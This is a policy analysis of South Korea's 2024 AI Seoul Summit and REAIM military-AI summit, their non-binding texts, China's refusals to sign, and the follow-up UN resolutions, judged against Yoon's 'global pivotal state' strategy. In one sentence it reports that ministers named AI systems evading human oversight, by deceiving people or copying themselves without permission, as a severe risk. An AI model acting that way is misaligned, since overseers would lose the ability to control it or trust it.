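# South Korea's 2024 AI summits and its "global pivotal state" strategy

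## What the "global pivotal state" strategy promised

South Korea hosted two international meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024. The AI Seoul Summit, co-hosted with the United Kingdom in May, dealt mainly with civilian AI. The September meeting, part of a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), was about military AI. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government presented both as evidence that South Korea, which had long followed rules made by others, now helped to make them. Yoon called such a country a "global pivotal state", which Korean officials shorten to GPS. The phrase predates the meetings by about two years and at first had nothing to do with AI.

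### From campaign phrase to strategy

The Global Vision Committee, a group of campaign advisers, introduced the phrase "global pivotal state" in January 2022, when Yoon was the conservative candidate for president, according to *South Korea as a global pivotal state*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank Brookings. The brief draws on Korean documents, Yoon's speeches and interviews with Korean experts. Yoon's team used the phrase to set him apart from the sitting president, Moon Jae-in, whose diplomacy they thought too timid and too focused on North Korea, and from the candidate of Moon's party, Lee Jae-myung, who later succeeded Yoon.

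A month later, Yoon (2022) took the idea to American readers in *South Korea Needs to Step Up*, an article for the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Yoon argued that the country "should no longer be confined to the Korean Peninsula" and should promote freedom, peace and prosperity well beyond it. Most of the article concerns relations with particular states: a deeper alliance with Washington, a firmer line towards Beijing and Pyongyang, and a repaired relationship with Tokyo. The article does not mention AI, and it discusses international rules mainly in a passage on cyberspace, where Yoon promised to support two United Nations (UN) working groups.

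Yoon took office in May 2022, and his government then wrote the phrase into two strategy documents. The Republic of Korea's *Strategy for a Free, Peaceful, and Prosperous Indo-Pacific Region* (2022), published that December, describes a global pivotal state as one that "actively seeks out agenda for cooperation and shapes discussions" in its region and the wider world. Six months later, the phrase became the subtitle of the country's main security document, the Republic of Korea's *The Yoon Suk Yeol Administration's National Security Strategy* (2023). The government never issued a separate paper defining the phrase, so readers have to piece its meaning together, as Brookings did.

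Brookings found three strands in the strategy, including liberal values and strategic weight. On values, Yoon used the word "freedom" at least 30 times in his inaugural address. In October 2022, Korea voted at the UN Human Rights Council for a debate on China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a subject on which earlier Korean governments had mostly kept quiet. The motion narrowly failed. Seeking strategic weight meant, in practice, moving closer to the United States and its allies. The Foreign Ministry's North American bureau, rather than its Asian one, led the drafting of the Indo-Pacific strategy. A ministry official told Brookings that Korea had been "losing its relevance relative to other U.S. allies" in the region.

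The remaining strand is global public goods, which benefit other countries no matter who pays for them. Foreign aid is the largest item, and Yoon planned to raise the 2024 aid budget by 43 per cent, to $5.2 billion. Brookings also counts international conferences as global public goods. On that reading, hosting a summit fulfils part of what the strategy promised, whatever the summit produces.

These promises are loose, perhaps deliberately. Pacheco Pardo (2023), writing for the Korea Economic Institute, called the phrase "global pivotal state" a "rallying cry" for South Korea to use its existing capabilities. The country cannot match the United States or China, so the practical question for Pacheco Pardo was whether it could act as a pivotal state "in particular areas of strength". South Korea's semiconductor and electronics industries gave it an obvious reason to count AI among those areas.

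### What a rule-maker does

Park Jin, Yoon's first foreign minister, made the promise about rules most plainly at a round table in Washington on 14 June 2022. *Opening Speech* (Park, 2022) looks back to the 1990s, when Park worked for President Kim Young-sam. Kim's globalisation campaign, *segyehwa*, meant bringing Korean life into line with existing foreign standards. "So we were a rule-taker," Park said. The country was now "making an important step towards emerging as a rule-maker", and the global pivotal state was the name for that ambition.

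Park's wording, "a step towards emerging", was careful. Park named no rule that Korea intended to make and did not mention AI. The speech's examples of setting new norms were joining the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework and cooperating with the Quad, the grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. Joining the framework is a modest example of rule-making, because it was an American initiative that President Biden had launched only weeks before.

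"Making rules" covers at least three activities: hosting the talks, drafting the text, and getting other states to follow it. A government can do any one of these without the others. Korea's earlier diplomacy includes an example of each, some more impressive than others.

Korea had the most practice at hosting. President Lee Myung-bak, in office from 2008 to 2013, called his foreign policy "Global Korea", and his government's 2009 security strategy had the same title. *Seoul's new national security strategy flips the script, Korean style* (The Strategist, 2023) describes the subtitle of Yoon's strategy as echoing "Global Korea". Under Lee, Seoul hosted the 2010 G20 summit, the first held outside the G7 group of rich democracies, and the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit. According to Brookings, Korea also acted as a bridge between developed and developing countries in 2010 and helped advance talks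 on giving China and others more weight in the International Monetary Fund. Korea had real influence over that negotiation, though this fell short of writing the result. Brookings concludes that Yoon's strategy may differ from Lee's in degree rather than in kind.

Both liberal and conservative governments hosted international conferences. The World Emerging Security Forum, a conference on new security threats that Yoon's government promised to keep hosting, first met in 2021, under Moon. In March 2023 Korea hosted a regional conference for the American-led Summit for Democracy, which produced a "Seoul Declaration" on corruption (separate from the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI). Korean officials were therefore well practiced at running such events by the time of the AI summits.

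The government gave the best example of Korean drafting in its 2022 strategy, which says that Korea "helped capture the significance of the rule of law" in the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the set of global goals that UN members adopted in 2015. This may well be true, but it is a single sentence from an interested party, with no mention of which words Korea proposed or who resisted them. Dozens of delegations work on a UN text, and the text doesn't show who wrote what, so a state can claim a share of the credit that nobody is in a position to check.

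Getting others to follow is the hardest of the three, and the nearest Korean precedent is the Global Green Growth Institute. It opened in Seoul in June 2010 to advise developing countries on low-carbon growth, using Korea's own development as a model. Two years later it became a full international organisation with 18 founding members, including Denmark, Australia, the United Kingdom, Cambodia and Vietnam. But joining an advisory body requires much less of a state than following a rule does, and Korea was still the institute's largest donor in 2023.

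### AI in the strategy documents

The earliest wording that could cover AI rules is in the Indo-Pacific strategy, where the government promised a leading role in "establishing new rules to govern emerging domains" without naming the domains. Further on, the strategy lists technologies for regional cooperation, including AI, semiconductors, quantum science and space, and there the government promised to "help shape" international standards and norms.

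The 2023 security strategy contains much more about AI, most of it about weapons. In the preface, Yoon warns that AI and big data will probably bring "unparalleled changes" for national security. The defence chapter lists "AI-based advanced combat capabilities" among five priorities for military reform. Each branch of the forces was to run pilot units in which soldiers work alongside AI-based unmanned systems, with more units to follow if the pilots went well. Because buying a new weapon took more than ten years, the government planned a faster track of three to five years for proven technology. It also wanted AI to analyse surveillance images quickly enough for the military to hit moving targets in North Korea.

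The strategy's chapter on economic security has about a page on rules for technology. In it, the government committed to joining talks on critical and emerging technologies early, so that "our stance and national interests are taken into account", and to working through standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and through the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. This is a sensible aim for a trading nation, but it is narrower than Park's, since a state can protect its interests in a negotiation without shaping the outcome for others. The page contains nothing specific to military AI.

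More surprisingly, South Korea's 2023 strategy does not mention the REAIM summits, although Korea had co-hosted the first one less than four months before publication. It describes the kinds of AI the Korean forces hoped to acquire but includes almost nothing about what limits they might accept. The strategy's connection to AI diplomacy has to come from other sources. Brookings makes it by listing the AI summits among Korea's global public goods, alongside Yoon's proposal for a UN agency on digital ethics that would deal with AI in particular.

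### The Hague, February 2023

That first REAIM summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) reported about 2,000 attendees from governments, companies, universities and civil society. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (the Foreign Ministry) said more than 80 countries took part.

The governments produced a 25-point Call to Action. According to Courthouse News, they ask states to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using AI for military purposes, to share good practice and to develop national frameworks. In the text, published by REAIM (2023), they also state that developing countries should share in the benefits of international exchange on the subject, and they invite companies, academics and civil society to join the discussion. The Call is not legally binding. Sterling (2023) reported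 for Reuters, in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, that human rights experts and academics objected that the Call left out the hardest problems, including autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action.

The range of signatories was the stronger part of the result. Sterling put their number at more than 60, while *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, counted 57 a month later. They included the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Courthouse News reported that 20 of the countries present had not signed when the meeting closed, for unclear reasons. The United States and China had also not settled on REAIM as the place to make rules. Reuters' *US, China, other nations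 urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that Washington put forward its own framework at the summit and that Beijing recommended working through the UN.

Korea was the junior co-host of the first summit. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the event, and Park (2023), in *Closing Remarks*, thanked the Dutch for their "exceptional leadership". There is little evidence about who drafted the text. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes it to the "over 50 states" that endorsed it, and none of these accounts credits Seoul with any particular wording. The endorsements are a respectable sign that states would support a common text on military AI, but The Hague deserves at least as much credit for them as Seoul. Korea's clearest gain was hosting the next summit. Kang (2023),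 in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*, reported for *The Korea Times* that the second summit would be in Korea the following year.

The civilian series began when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and South Korea, signed a declaration there on the risks of the most advanced AI models.

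Korea agreed to co-host the follow-up within months. In *Opening Remarks* to a forum held alongside the May 2024 summit, Park's successor as foreign minister, Cho (2024), thanked the United Kingdom for its "visionary leadership". Both AI summits that Korea hosted in 2024 belonged to series that had started in Europe.

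## The government's case: two summits in one year

The government based its claim to be a rule-maker on what Korea did with the two summit series once they reached Seoul. Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, presented the 21 May summit as a stage in his own campaign for new digital norms. He recalled calling for them at the UN General Assembly, New York University and the Sorbonne, and cited the "Digital Bill of Rights" that his government had announced in September 2023, with its five principles of freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. He called the summit an opportunity "to make progress in forming AI norms and governance on a global scale".

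The Foreign Ministry later added the phrase "global pivotal state", which Yoon had not used in those remarks. On 22 May, Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks, AI Global Forum*, argued that a leading producer of both AI software and hardware could "help shape the rules of the road", and named the coming REAIM summit as part of that work. When REAIM opened on 9 September, Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, said Korea was acting "in line with our aspiration to serve as a Global Pivotal State", as an early champion of REAIM on the military side and by upholding the Seoul Declaration on the civilian side. Three days later, in the ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), officials treated that status as already achieved, writing that the government, "as a global pivotal state", would continue "its leadership on setting norms and governance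 for AI".

The Dutch government repeated this claim before the September summit. Its paper *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024) called Korea a Global Pivotal State that had "led the global debate about AI in general". Praise from a co-host is weak evidence, and the reason the Dutch gave was the undisputed fact that Korea had hosted two other AI-related summits that year.

The government also argues that Korea could connect two discussions that other countries kept apart, because it hosted both within four months. Korea took over a British meeting about the dangers of the most advanced AI models and widened it, and heads of government signed the result. It then took over a Dutch-led series on military AI and produced a more specific text than the first summit in that series had.

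### Who ran what

The May meeting was smaller than its name suggests. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), published by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT just after the Bletchley summit, described the next event as a "mini virtual summit" to review progress before a second full one. Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a 90-minute video meeting of leaders on the evening of 21 May, according to the schedule in Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The next afternoon, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and his British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, chaired an in-person ministers' session at a research institute in Seoul. The Foreign Ministry held its AI Global Forum at the same site that day. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that there were technically two conferences,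 with mostly the same participants.

REAIM was a larger event. The Foreign Ministry and the Defence Ministry organised it, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts, and invited 2,000 participants from 90 countries (The Korea Times, 2024). Cho chaired the ministers' round table, and the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, gave a keynote speech. Another 47 smaller sessions had contributions from 62 organisations.

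The Foreign Ministry was thus the only one of the three with a leading role in both months. How well the three worked together is harder to judge. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) held a planning meeting for REAIM on 3 June with the Defence Ministry, the three armed services, two defence research bodies and the data protection regulator. Lee Won Ik, the ambassador in charge of preparations, told them that the two summits showed Korea "playing a pivotal role in the establishment of international norms regarding AI". The list of those present does not name the Science Ministry, which had finished its own summit twelve days earlier, but the list ends with "among others", so the ministry may have sent someone. Officials recorded coordination with two defence meetings in the same week as REAIM, but left no record of discussing how REAIM might use the results from May.

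There is no real evidence of rivalry between the Science and Foreign ministries either. In 2023 the Science Ministry called itself the ministry responsible for "trustworthy and safe AI" and promised to work closely with the Foreign Ministry. The Foreign Ministry's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Launches AI Diplomacy Division* (2025) lists the AI Seoul Summit among events the ministry had hosted and does not mention the Science Ministry, but that looks like ordinary competition for credit. The president's office, which sits above both ministries, had its science adviser and a deputy director of national security brief reporters together on the May summit.

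### What the May summit produced

Governments agreed on three texts over the two days, and companies made two sets of promises. All of it was voluntary. The texts appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

At the leaders' session, ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union agreed to the nine-paragraph Seoul Declaration. In it, they call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and support making different countries' AI rules compatible. Much of the rest endorses work already under way elsewhere, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

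The same leaders attached a Statement of Intent on AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test advanced models. The United States and Britain had announced the first two around the time of Bletchley, and Japan, Canada and Korea had since announced plans for their own. The leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed possible joint work, including sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building common tests. According to CSIS, this was when the idea of a safety institute reached "significant international scale". The arrangement had no budget or secretariat. The first plan to convene it came from the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who announced a meeting in San Francisco for later that year, according to Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

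The ministers' statement has more signatories, 27 countries and the EU, and more substance on risk. Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that a Korean presidential official had predicted "noticeable progress" since Bletchley in defining the risks. The ministers made some progress by naming two capabilities of AI systems that could pose severe risks: giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They did not say how much of either capability is too much, but aimed to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. China took part in the ministers' session, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign the statement.

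Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them. Each promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models, and not to develop a model if it could not mitigate them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional signatories up to February 2025.

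The Seoul AI Business Pledge, announced a day later at the forum, is the softer of the two and has more Korean signatories. Six of its 14 companies are Korean: Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao. According to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024), they and eight foreign firms promised to spread the benefits of AI, label AI-generated content with watermarks and cooperate on standards. The article includes no condition under which a company would have to stop work on a model.

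### What Korea added to the British agenda

The Bletchley summit had focused on safety. Before the May summit, Wang Yun-jong, the deputy director of national security, said Korea would present the world with "three principles for AI governance: safety, innovation and inclusivity" (Son, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*). All three are in the Seoul Declaration, and the ministers organised their statement under them. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* credits Korea, as co-host, with broadening the discussion. Korea can fairly claim to have set the agenda, although the Bletchley Declaration had already touched on inclusive AI and Sunak endorsed the three goals in a joint newspaper article with Yoon.

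The meaning of the two additions is less clear. On innovation, Yoon spoke of "free and open research and development", and the Science Ministry had told other governments at Bletchley that Korea wanted minimal regulation to avoid holding back industry. Yoon's science adviser, Park Sang-wook, also expected leadership on norms to help make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. Inclusivity meant, among other things, narrowing the gap in AI between rich countries and the Global South. But the leaders who adopted it on 21 May all came from rich economies. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined only at the ministers' level the next day. CSIS also finds "some merit" in the criticism that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit distinctive.

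A better, though small, sign of Korean drafting is the language on low-power chips. In a speech at Bletchley, the Korean minister Lee Jong-ho had pressed for AI chips that use less electricity. Six months later, in a text that 27 countries signed, ministers encouraged companies to use "low-power AI chips" and environmentally friendly data centres. In this kind of diplomacy, one can rarely trace an idea from a minister's speech to a signed text. This one is modest and suits a country that makes chips. Yoon's Digital Bill of Rights, a much more ambitious attempt to set norms, appears in none of the three texts.

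In closing the leaders' session, Yoon also argued that the Seoul Declaration raised to leaders' level what ministers had agreed at Bletchley, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. He was right about the rank, but the number of countries fell from 28 to ten. The hosts did not quite agree on who was leading. Lee hoped for a "Seoul Effect" and Cho called the Declaration "a new standard for international discussions on AI governance", according to Asia Business Daily's *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. On the same day, Donelan spoke of a "Bletchley Effect" and said that Britain would "continue to play the leading role".

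### The Blueprint for Action

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint for Action when REAIM closed on 10 September, but China did not. Support had barely grown since the 2023 Call to Action, though the text had changed more. The non-binding Blueprint has 20 paragraphs in three parts (REAIM, 2024).

The first part concerns international peace and security. The endorsing states recognise that military AI could protect civilians through greater precision, but could also contribute to an arms race or make it easier to start a war. They single out five uses: weapons, systems that advise commanders in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

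Paragraph 5, which has drawn the most attention, stresses that AI must not help anyone to spread weapons of mass destruction, and that it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This seems to include both the analysis that reaches a leader beforehand and the steps that carry out an order afterwards. However, the paragraph calls such decisions "sovereign", so each nuclear power still decides its own arrangements. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) treats the clause as part of a growing consensus and notes that the American and Chinese leaders agreed on a similar point, without a formal document, in November 2024.

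The second part covers how to put responsible AI into practice. Paragraph 9 has six principles, two of which concern people. Humans remain responsible and accountable for what military AI does, and that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", so a commander cannot blame the software for picking the wrong target. States should also maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The document does not define "appropriate", so one army could require an officer to approve every strike while another had an officer approve a mission and left the rest to the machine, and both could claim to comply.

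In paragraph 12 of the Blueprint, the states stress that work on responsible AI can go on in parallel with research, development and experimentation and does "not hamper" them. A defence ministry could therefore endorse the Blueprint without delaying any programme, which probably helped to attract signatures. The same wording leaves critics of a particular weapon with little in the Blueprint to cite against it.

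In the third part, on future governance, the states want open discussion, help for developing countries and, in paragraph 18, a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that can keep pace with technology. Flexibility is reasonable because a detailed rule about today's systems could be obsolete within a couple of years, but it is hard to tell when a state has broken a flexible rule.

The Blueprint goes further than the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) in some places. The Call does not contain the word "weapon". The Blueprint's nuclear clause, its encouragement of legal reviews and its reference to control over the use of force are new, while the principle of human responsibility was already in the Call. The text on data is weaker than before. In 2023 the signatories affirmed that states should establish data governance from the early design phase, but in 2024 they acknowledged a need for "further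 discussions" about it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that the process was "getting more towards action", according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024). Korean officials were more modest, saying that the document covered much of the same ground as other texts, such as the American declaration on military AI.

The Blueprint does not ban anything, including autonomous weapons, and it has no deadlines or means of checking what states do. The word "verification" appears twice, once about using AI to monitor arms control agreements and once about engineers testing their own systems. The verb "commit" introduces only three of the 20 paragraphs, all of which promise more discussion or cooperation. RSIS also notes that the Blueprint lacks guidance on implementation and any promise of money, and suggests that the five co-hosts each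 lead a working group.

### One host for two discussions

The most distinctive part of Korea's case is the link between the civilian and military talks. Such a link makes sense because the signatories of the Call to Action noted that AI develops mainly in the civilian world, so armies will often adapt technology that companies built for other customers. If governments discuss companies and armies separately, each group may assume that the other is dealing with the overlap. Korea hosted both groups, and its foreign minister mentioned each summit at the other. Ramage, writing for the Korea Economic Institute, a registered agent in Washington of a Korean state research body, expected REAIM to be one of the next steps towards a common framework.

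The documents from the two summits hardly refer to each other, though. None of the three May texts mentions REAIM or military AI. The Seoul Declaration lists the forums the leaders mean to work with, from the G20 to the Council of Europe, but omits the REAIM summit that South Korea was to host less than four months later. Several key passages apply only to "commercially" or "publicly" available AI, which would exclude a system built for an army. In paragraph 19 of the Blueprint, the states acknowledge many related efforts, including the American declaration and the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but don't name the AI Seoul Summit. At most it falls under "relevant regional and international conferences".

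The two summits overlapped somewhat in substance. In May the ministers worried about AI helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and in September the REAIM states extended the concern to governments and to all weapons of mass destruction. The May ministers also sought measurable thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous. This approach could have helped defence ministries choose which commercial models to buy, but the Blueprint did not include it. Both groups also backed human oversight and help for developing countries, but these positions are common in AI diplomacy, so the second Seoul meeting need not have taken them from the first.

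Other countries also took part in both discussions. Britain co-hosted both summits, although it joined REAIM's hosts late, and all five REAIM co-hosts had signed the ministers' statement in May. Korea's particular advantage was that its Foreign Ministry had organised events on both sides. In February 2025 the ministry opened an AI Diplomacy Division, an obvious place to bring the two discussions together. The announcement cites the AI Seoul Summit and the Summit for Democracy, held in Seoul in March 2024, as examples of the ministry's work on AI, but does not mention REAIM.

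## The sceptics' case and what other states did next

Critics of Yoon's strategy doubt that the two summits and the texts governments signed made South Korea a rule-maker. The texts are not binding, and the critics consider the strategy mostly talk.

Lami Kim, a security scholar, made the broadest version of this case in *Foreign Policy* on 4 April 2025, the day the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. Kim noted that Yoon had attended a NATO summit, aided Ukraine and increased development aid, but found the Indo-Pacific strategy "more aspirational than strategic", with no concrete measures for goals such as stability in the Taiwan Strait. In the summary by DKI APCSS (2025), the US Defense Department institute where Kim teaches, the vision was "largely rhetorical and lacking in substantive achievement". Part of the evidence is that Yoon's government praised freedom, human rights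 and the rule of law in general, but avoided definite positions when they were politically risky.

Kim's examples come from Asian security, so they can't show that the AI summits failed. They do suggest a useful test, which is whether Korea ever gave anything up for a rule it proposed. It probably didn't for the 2024 texts, because they required so little of the states that signed them. Critics of the Call to Action and the Blueprint for Action made narrower versions of the same complaint.

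The sceptics have a good point about how much credit South Korea deserves for hosting. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, a July 2026 analysis, describes REAIM as a process that the Netherlands created, with Seoul as one of its three venues so far. But a non-binding text can still matter if other states build on it, and the evidence on whether they have is more mixed.

### China's refusals

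China signed the first text in each series in 2023. In 2024 it took part in both Seoul meetings but signed neither the ministers' statement nor the Blueprint. In February 2025 it signed the statement from the next civilian summit, in Paris. This pattern lends some support to the serious charge that Yoon made Korea a less acceptable host for states outside the American camp by moving it closer to Washington.

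Beijing does not appear to have explained either refusal in detail. Its votes on the yearly UN resolution on military AI, which Korea and the Netherlands sponsor, suggest a different motive. In November 2025 the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted separately on 14 paragraphs of that resolution, and China supported all of them, according to the roll calls in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

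Some of those paragraphs were close to REAIM's own language. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Russia's delegate complains that two of them promote closed formats, above all the REAIM summits, and that others rely on the "so called concept of responsible use". China voted for these paragraphs too, so it was apparently willing to support REAIM's vocabulary in a UN document, though it declined to sign what REAIM produced.

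The simplest explanation for China's decision not to sign the Blueprint is that it prefers the UN as a venue, but it had already said so in The Hague and still signed the Call to Action there. The Blueprint was more specific and had a new clause on nuclear weapons, so its content may also have mattered. South Korea's alliance with the United States may have played some part, but China also declined to sign at the third REAIM summit, which Spain hosted after Yoon had left office.

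Russia has openly made the charge of alignment, telling the First Committee that the resolution promoted "an exclusively Western approach" and calling REAIM "destructive". According to Just Security, the organisers never invited Russia to any summit in the series because of its invasion of Ukraine. Yoon's foreign policy was therefore not the cause, but Russia's exclusion meant that REAIM could not be universal. Iran objected that the word "responsible" was ambiguous and served to restrict some countries' access to technology. Belarus had a more practical complaint, that the sponsors had left key concepts undefined, which is also a weakness of the Blueprint.

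Kim, by contrast, faults Yoon for responding weakly to China's conduct in the South China Sea. A firmer response would hardly have made Beijing more willing to sign a text in Seoul.

### Votes at the United Nations

South Korea and the Netherlands first brought their resolution to the UN within two months of the Seoul summit. The First Committee votes on such resolutions in the autumn, and the full General Assembly usually votes on them in December.

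| Vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | For | Against |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | For | For | Against |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 163–5–5 | Against | For | Against |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | For | Against |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 171 for | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

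These majorities are far larger than REAIM's 61 endorsements in Seoul. More than 60 states co-sponsored the 2025 text, including Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and most of Europe. For a country trying to persuade others to join it, this is a better result than either 2024 summit produced.

The sponsors also won so many votes partly because they asked for so little. In the same session, the Assembly passed another resolution, which demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by only 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Britain voted against it, despite having co-hosted the REAIM summit at which states called human control over nuclear decisions "especially crucial". It may have disliked other parts of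 the resolution, which looks ahead to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Even so, the vote suggests that the Seoul wording had not committed Britain to very much.

The largest change in the table is in the US vote. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution, and the United States was not among the six abstainers, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) confirms that the United States voted in favour. A year later, under President Trump, it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against. The US delegation argued that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

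The votes on individual paragraphs fit that explanation. The United States opposed the paragraph that set up UN talks in Geneva, but supported one of the two that Russia had criticised for promoting REAIM. In November 2025, at least, Washington objected more to the UN's role than to the summits.

The United States also voted against much else that autumn. It cast the only vote against the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all members. It alone opposed a paragraph of Korea's resolution on young people and disarmament, which states had always adopted by consensus. The American change is therefore weak evidence that Korean diplomacy failed.

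In 2025 South Korea led a text that its main ally, the United States, opposed and China supported. This counts against the charge of alignment, since a state merely carrying Washington's position would not have done it. But Yoon had left office by then. The two allies agreed on the resolution while he was president, so nobody can know whether he would have persisted without American support.

### From a report to a "structured dialogue"

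In the first resolution, the Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on existing and proposed norms, with a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the resolution a "landmark". Until then, multilateral talks had dealt with military AI only in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, according to UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*. Software that recommends targets or plans to a commander, for example, had no UN forum of its own.

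The institute isn't a neutral judge of Korean diplomacy, because South Korea and Spain paid for its study of regional consultations on the subject, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026). Still, the point about scope is sound, and this may be the clearest case of Korea and the Netherlands changing what other governments discuss. The wider scope also let the sponsors avoid the dispute over whether to ban autonomous weapons.

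The Secretary-General's report came out in June 2025. Even Russia, which had voted against asking for it, sent in a detailed contribution.

In the second resolution, states agreed to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate described this as a "gradual step by step approach" and said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". That probably helped win over states still working out their own policies. It also means the sponsors have never said what rule, if any, they ultimately want.

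The Geneva exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026, without the United States. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). They reached no consensus on any, and Russia rejected all the binding ones, but participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states spend the next few months considering what the Assembly might do in the autumn.

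States agreed more about process. Most wanted a new UN forum open to every member, and many saw a working group as the obvious choice, according to Just Security. China supported a new process. Russia did not object, provided that the forum worked by consensus, which would let any one state block a result. A separate group of states was already discussing autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional arms. The timing was awkward because the First Committee would vote before the treaty's members decided that group's future in mid-November.

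The committee adopted the third resolution on 30 October 2026. Nguyen (2026) reports that 171 states supported it and that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, in an article on the Korean government's website titled *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The phrase suggests something firmer than three days of informal talks but weaker than the working group many states wanted. The sponsors may have been waiting for the November decision.

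Nguyen's statement that the UN "has adopted" the resolution is premature, because as of 5 December 2026 there was no public record of a vote by the full Assembly. The article also calls it the "first and only" UN resolution of its kind. It was the first, but the Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command makes "only" hard to defend.

UNIDIR's forum on military AI, due to launch that same month, is a separate project. It belongs to a new UNIDIR centre that all five major nuclear powers have helped to fund, according to the institute's head (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The United States may therefore still fund UN research on military AI even though it opposes UN talks on the subject.

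So far, the resolutions have produced a report, a meeting and a plan for further meetings. Iran's delegate pointed out in 2025 that 25 years of UN talks on cyber security had left states divided over how international law applies. But those talks did eventually produce a permanent forum, and even Belarus, which did not support the Korean-Dutch text, welcomed the forum.

### The next summits

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration. South Korea endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. South Korea was no longer the host but belonged to the group of states that sponsored both the summits and the UN resolution.

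This is the sceptics' best evidence. Support had fallen by more than two-fifths since Seoul, and the United States, which had backed both earlier texts, did not back this one. The drop probably owed more to Washington's change of policy than to anything Korea did in 2024. But a country that sets rules needs others to keep following them, and REAIM had lost the two strongest military powers among its original signatories.

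Military use of AI was also moving faster than the diplomacy. Later that month the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran. According to Klare, American forces used the AI-enabled Maven Smart System to help identify targets in the strikes. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, treats such uses as a test of whether multilateral institutions are still credible. The Blueprint does not define "appropriate" human involvement, so it would have been little help to anyone who wanted to object.

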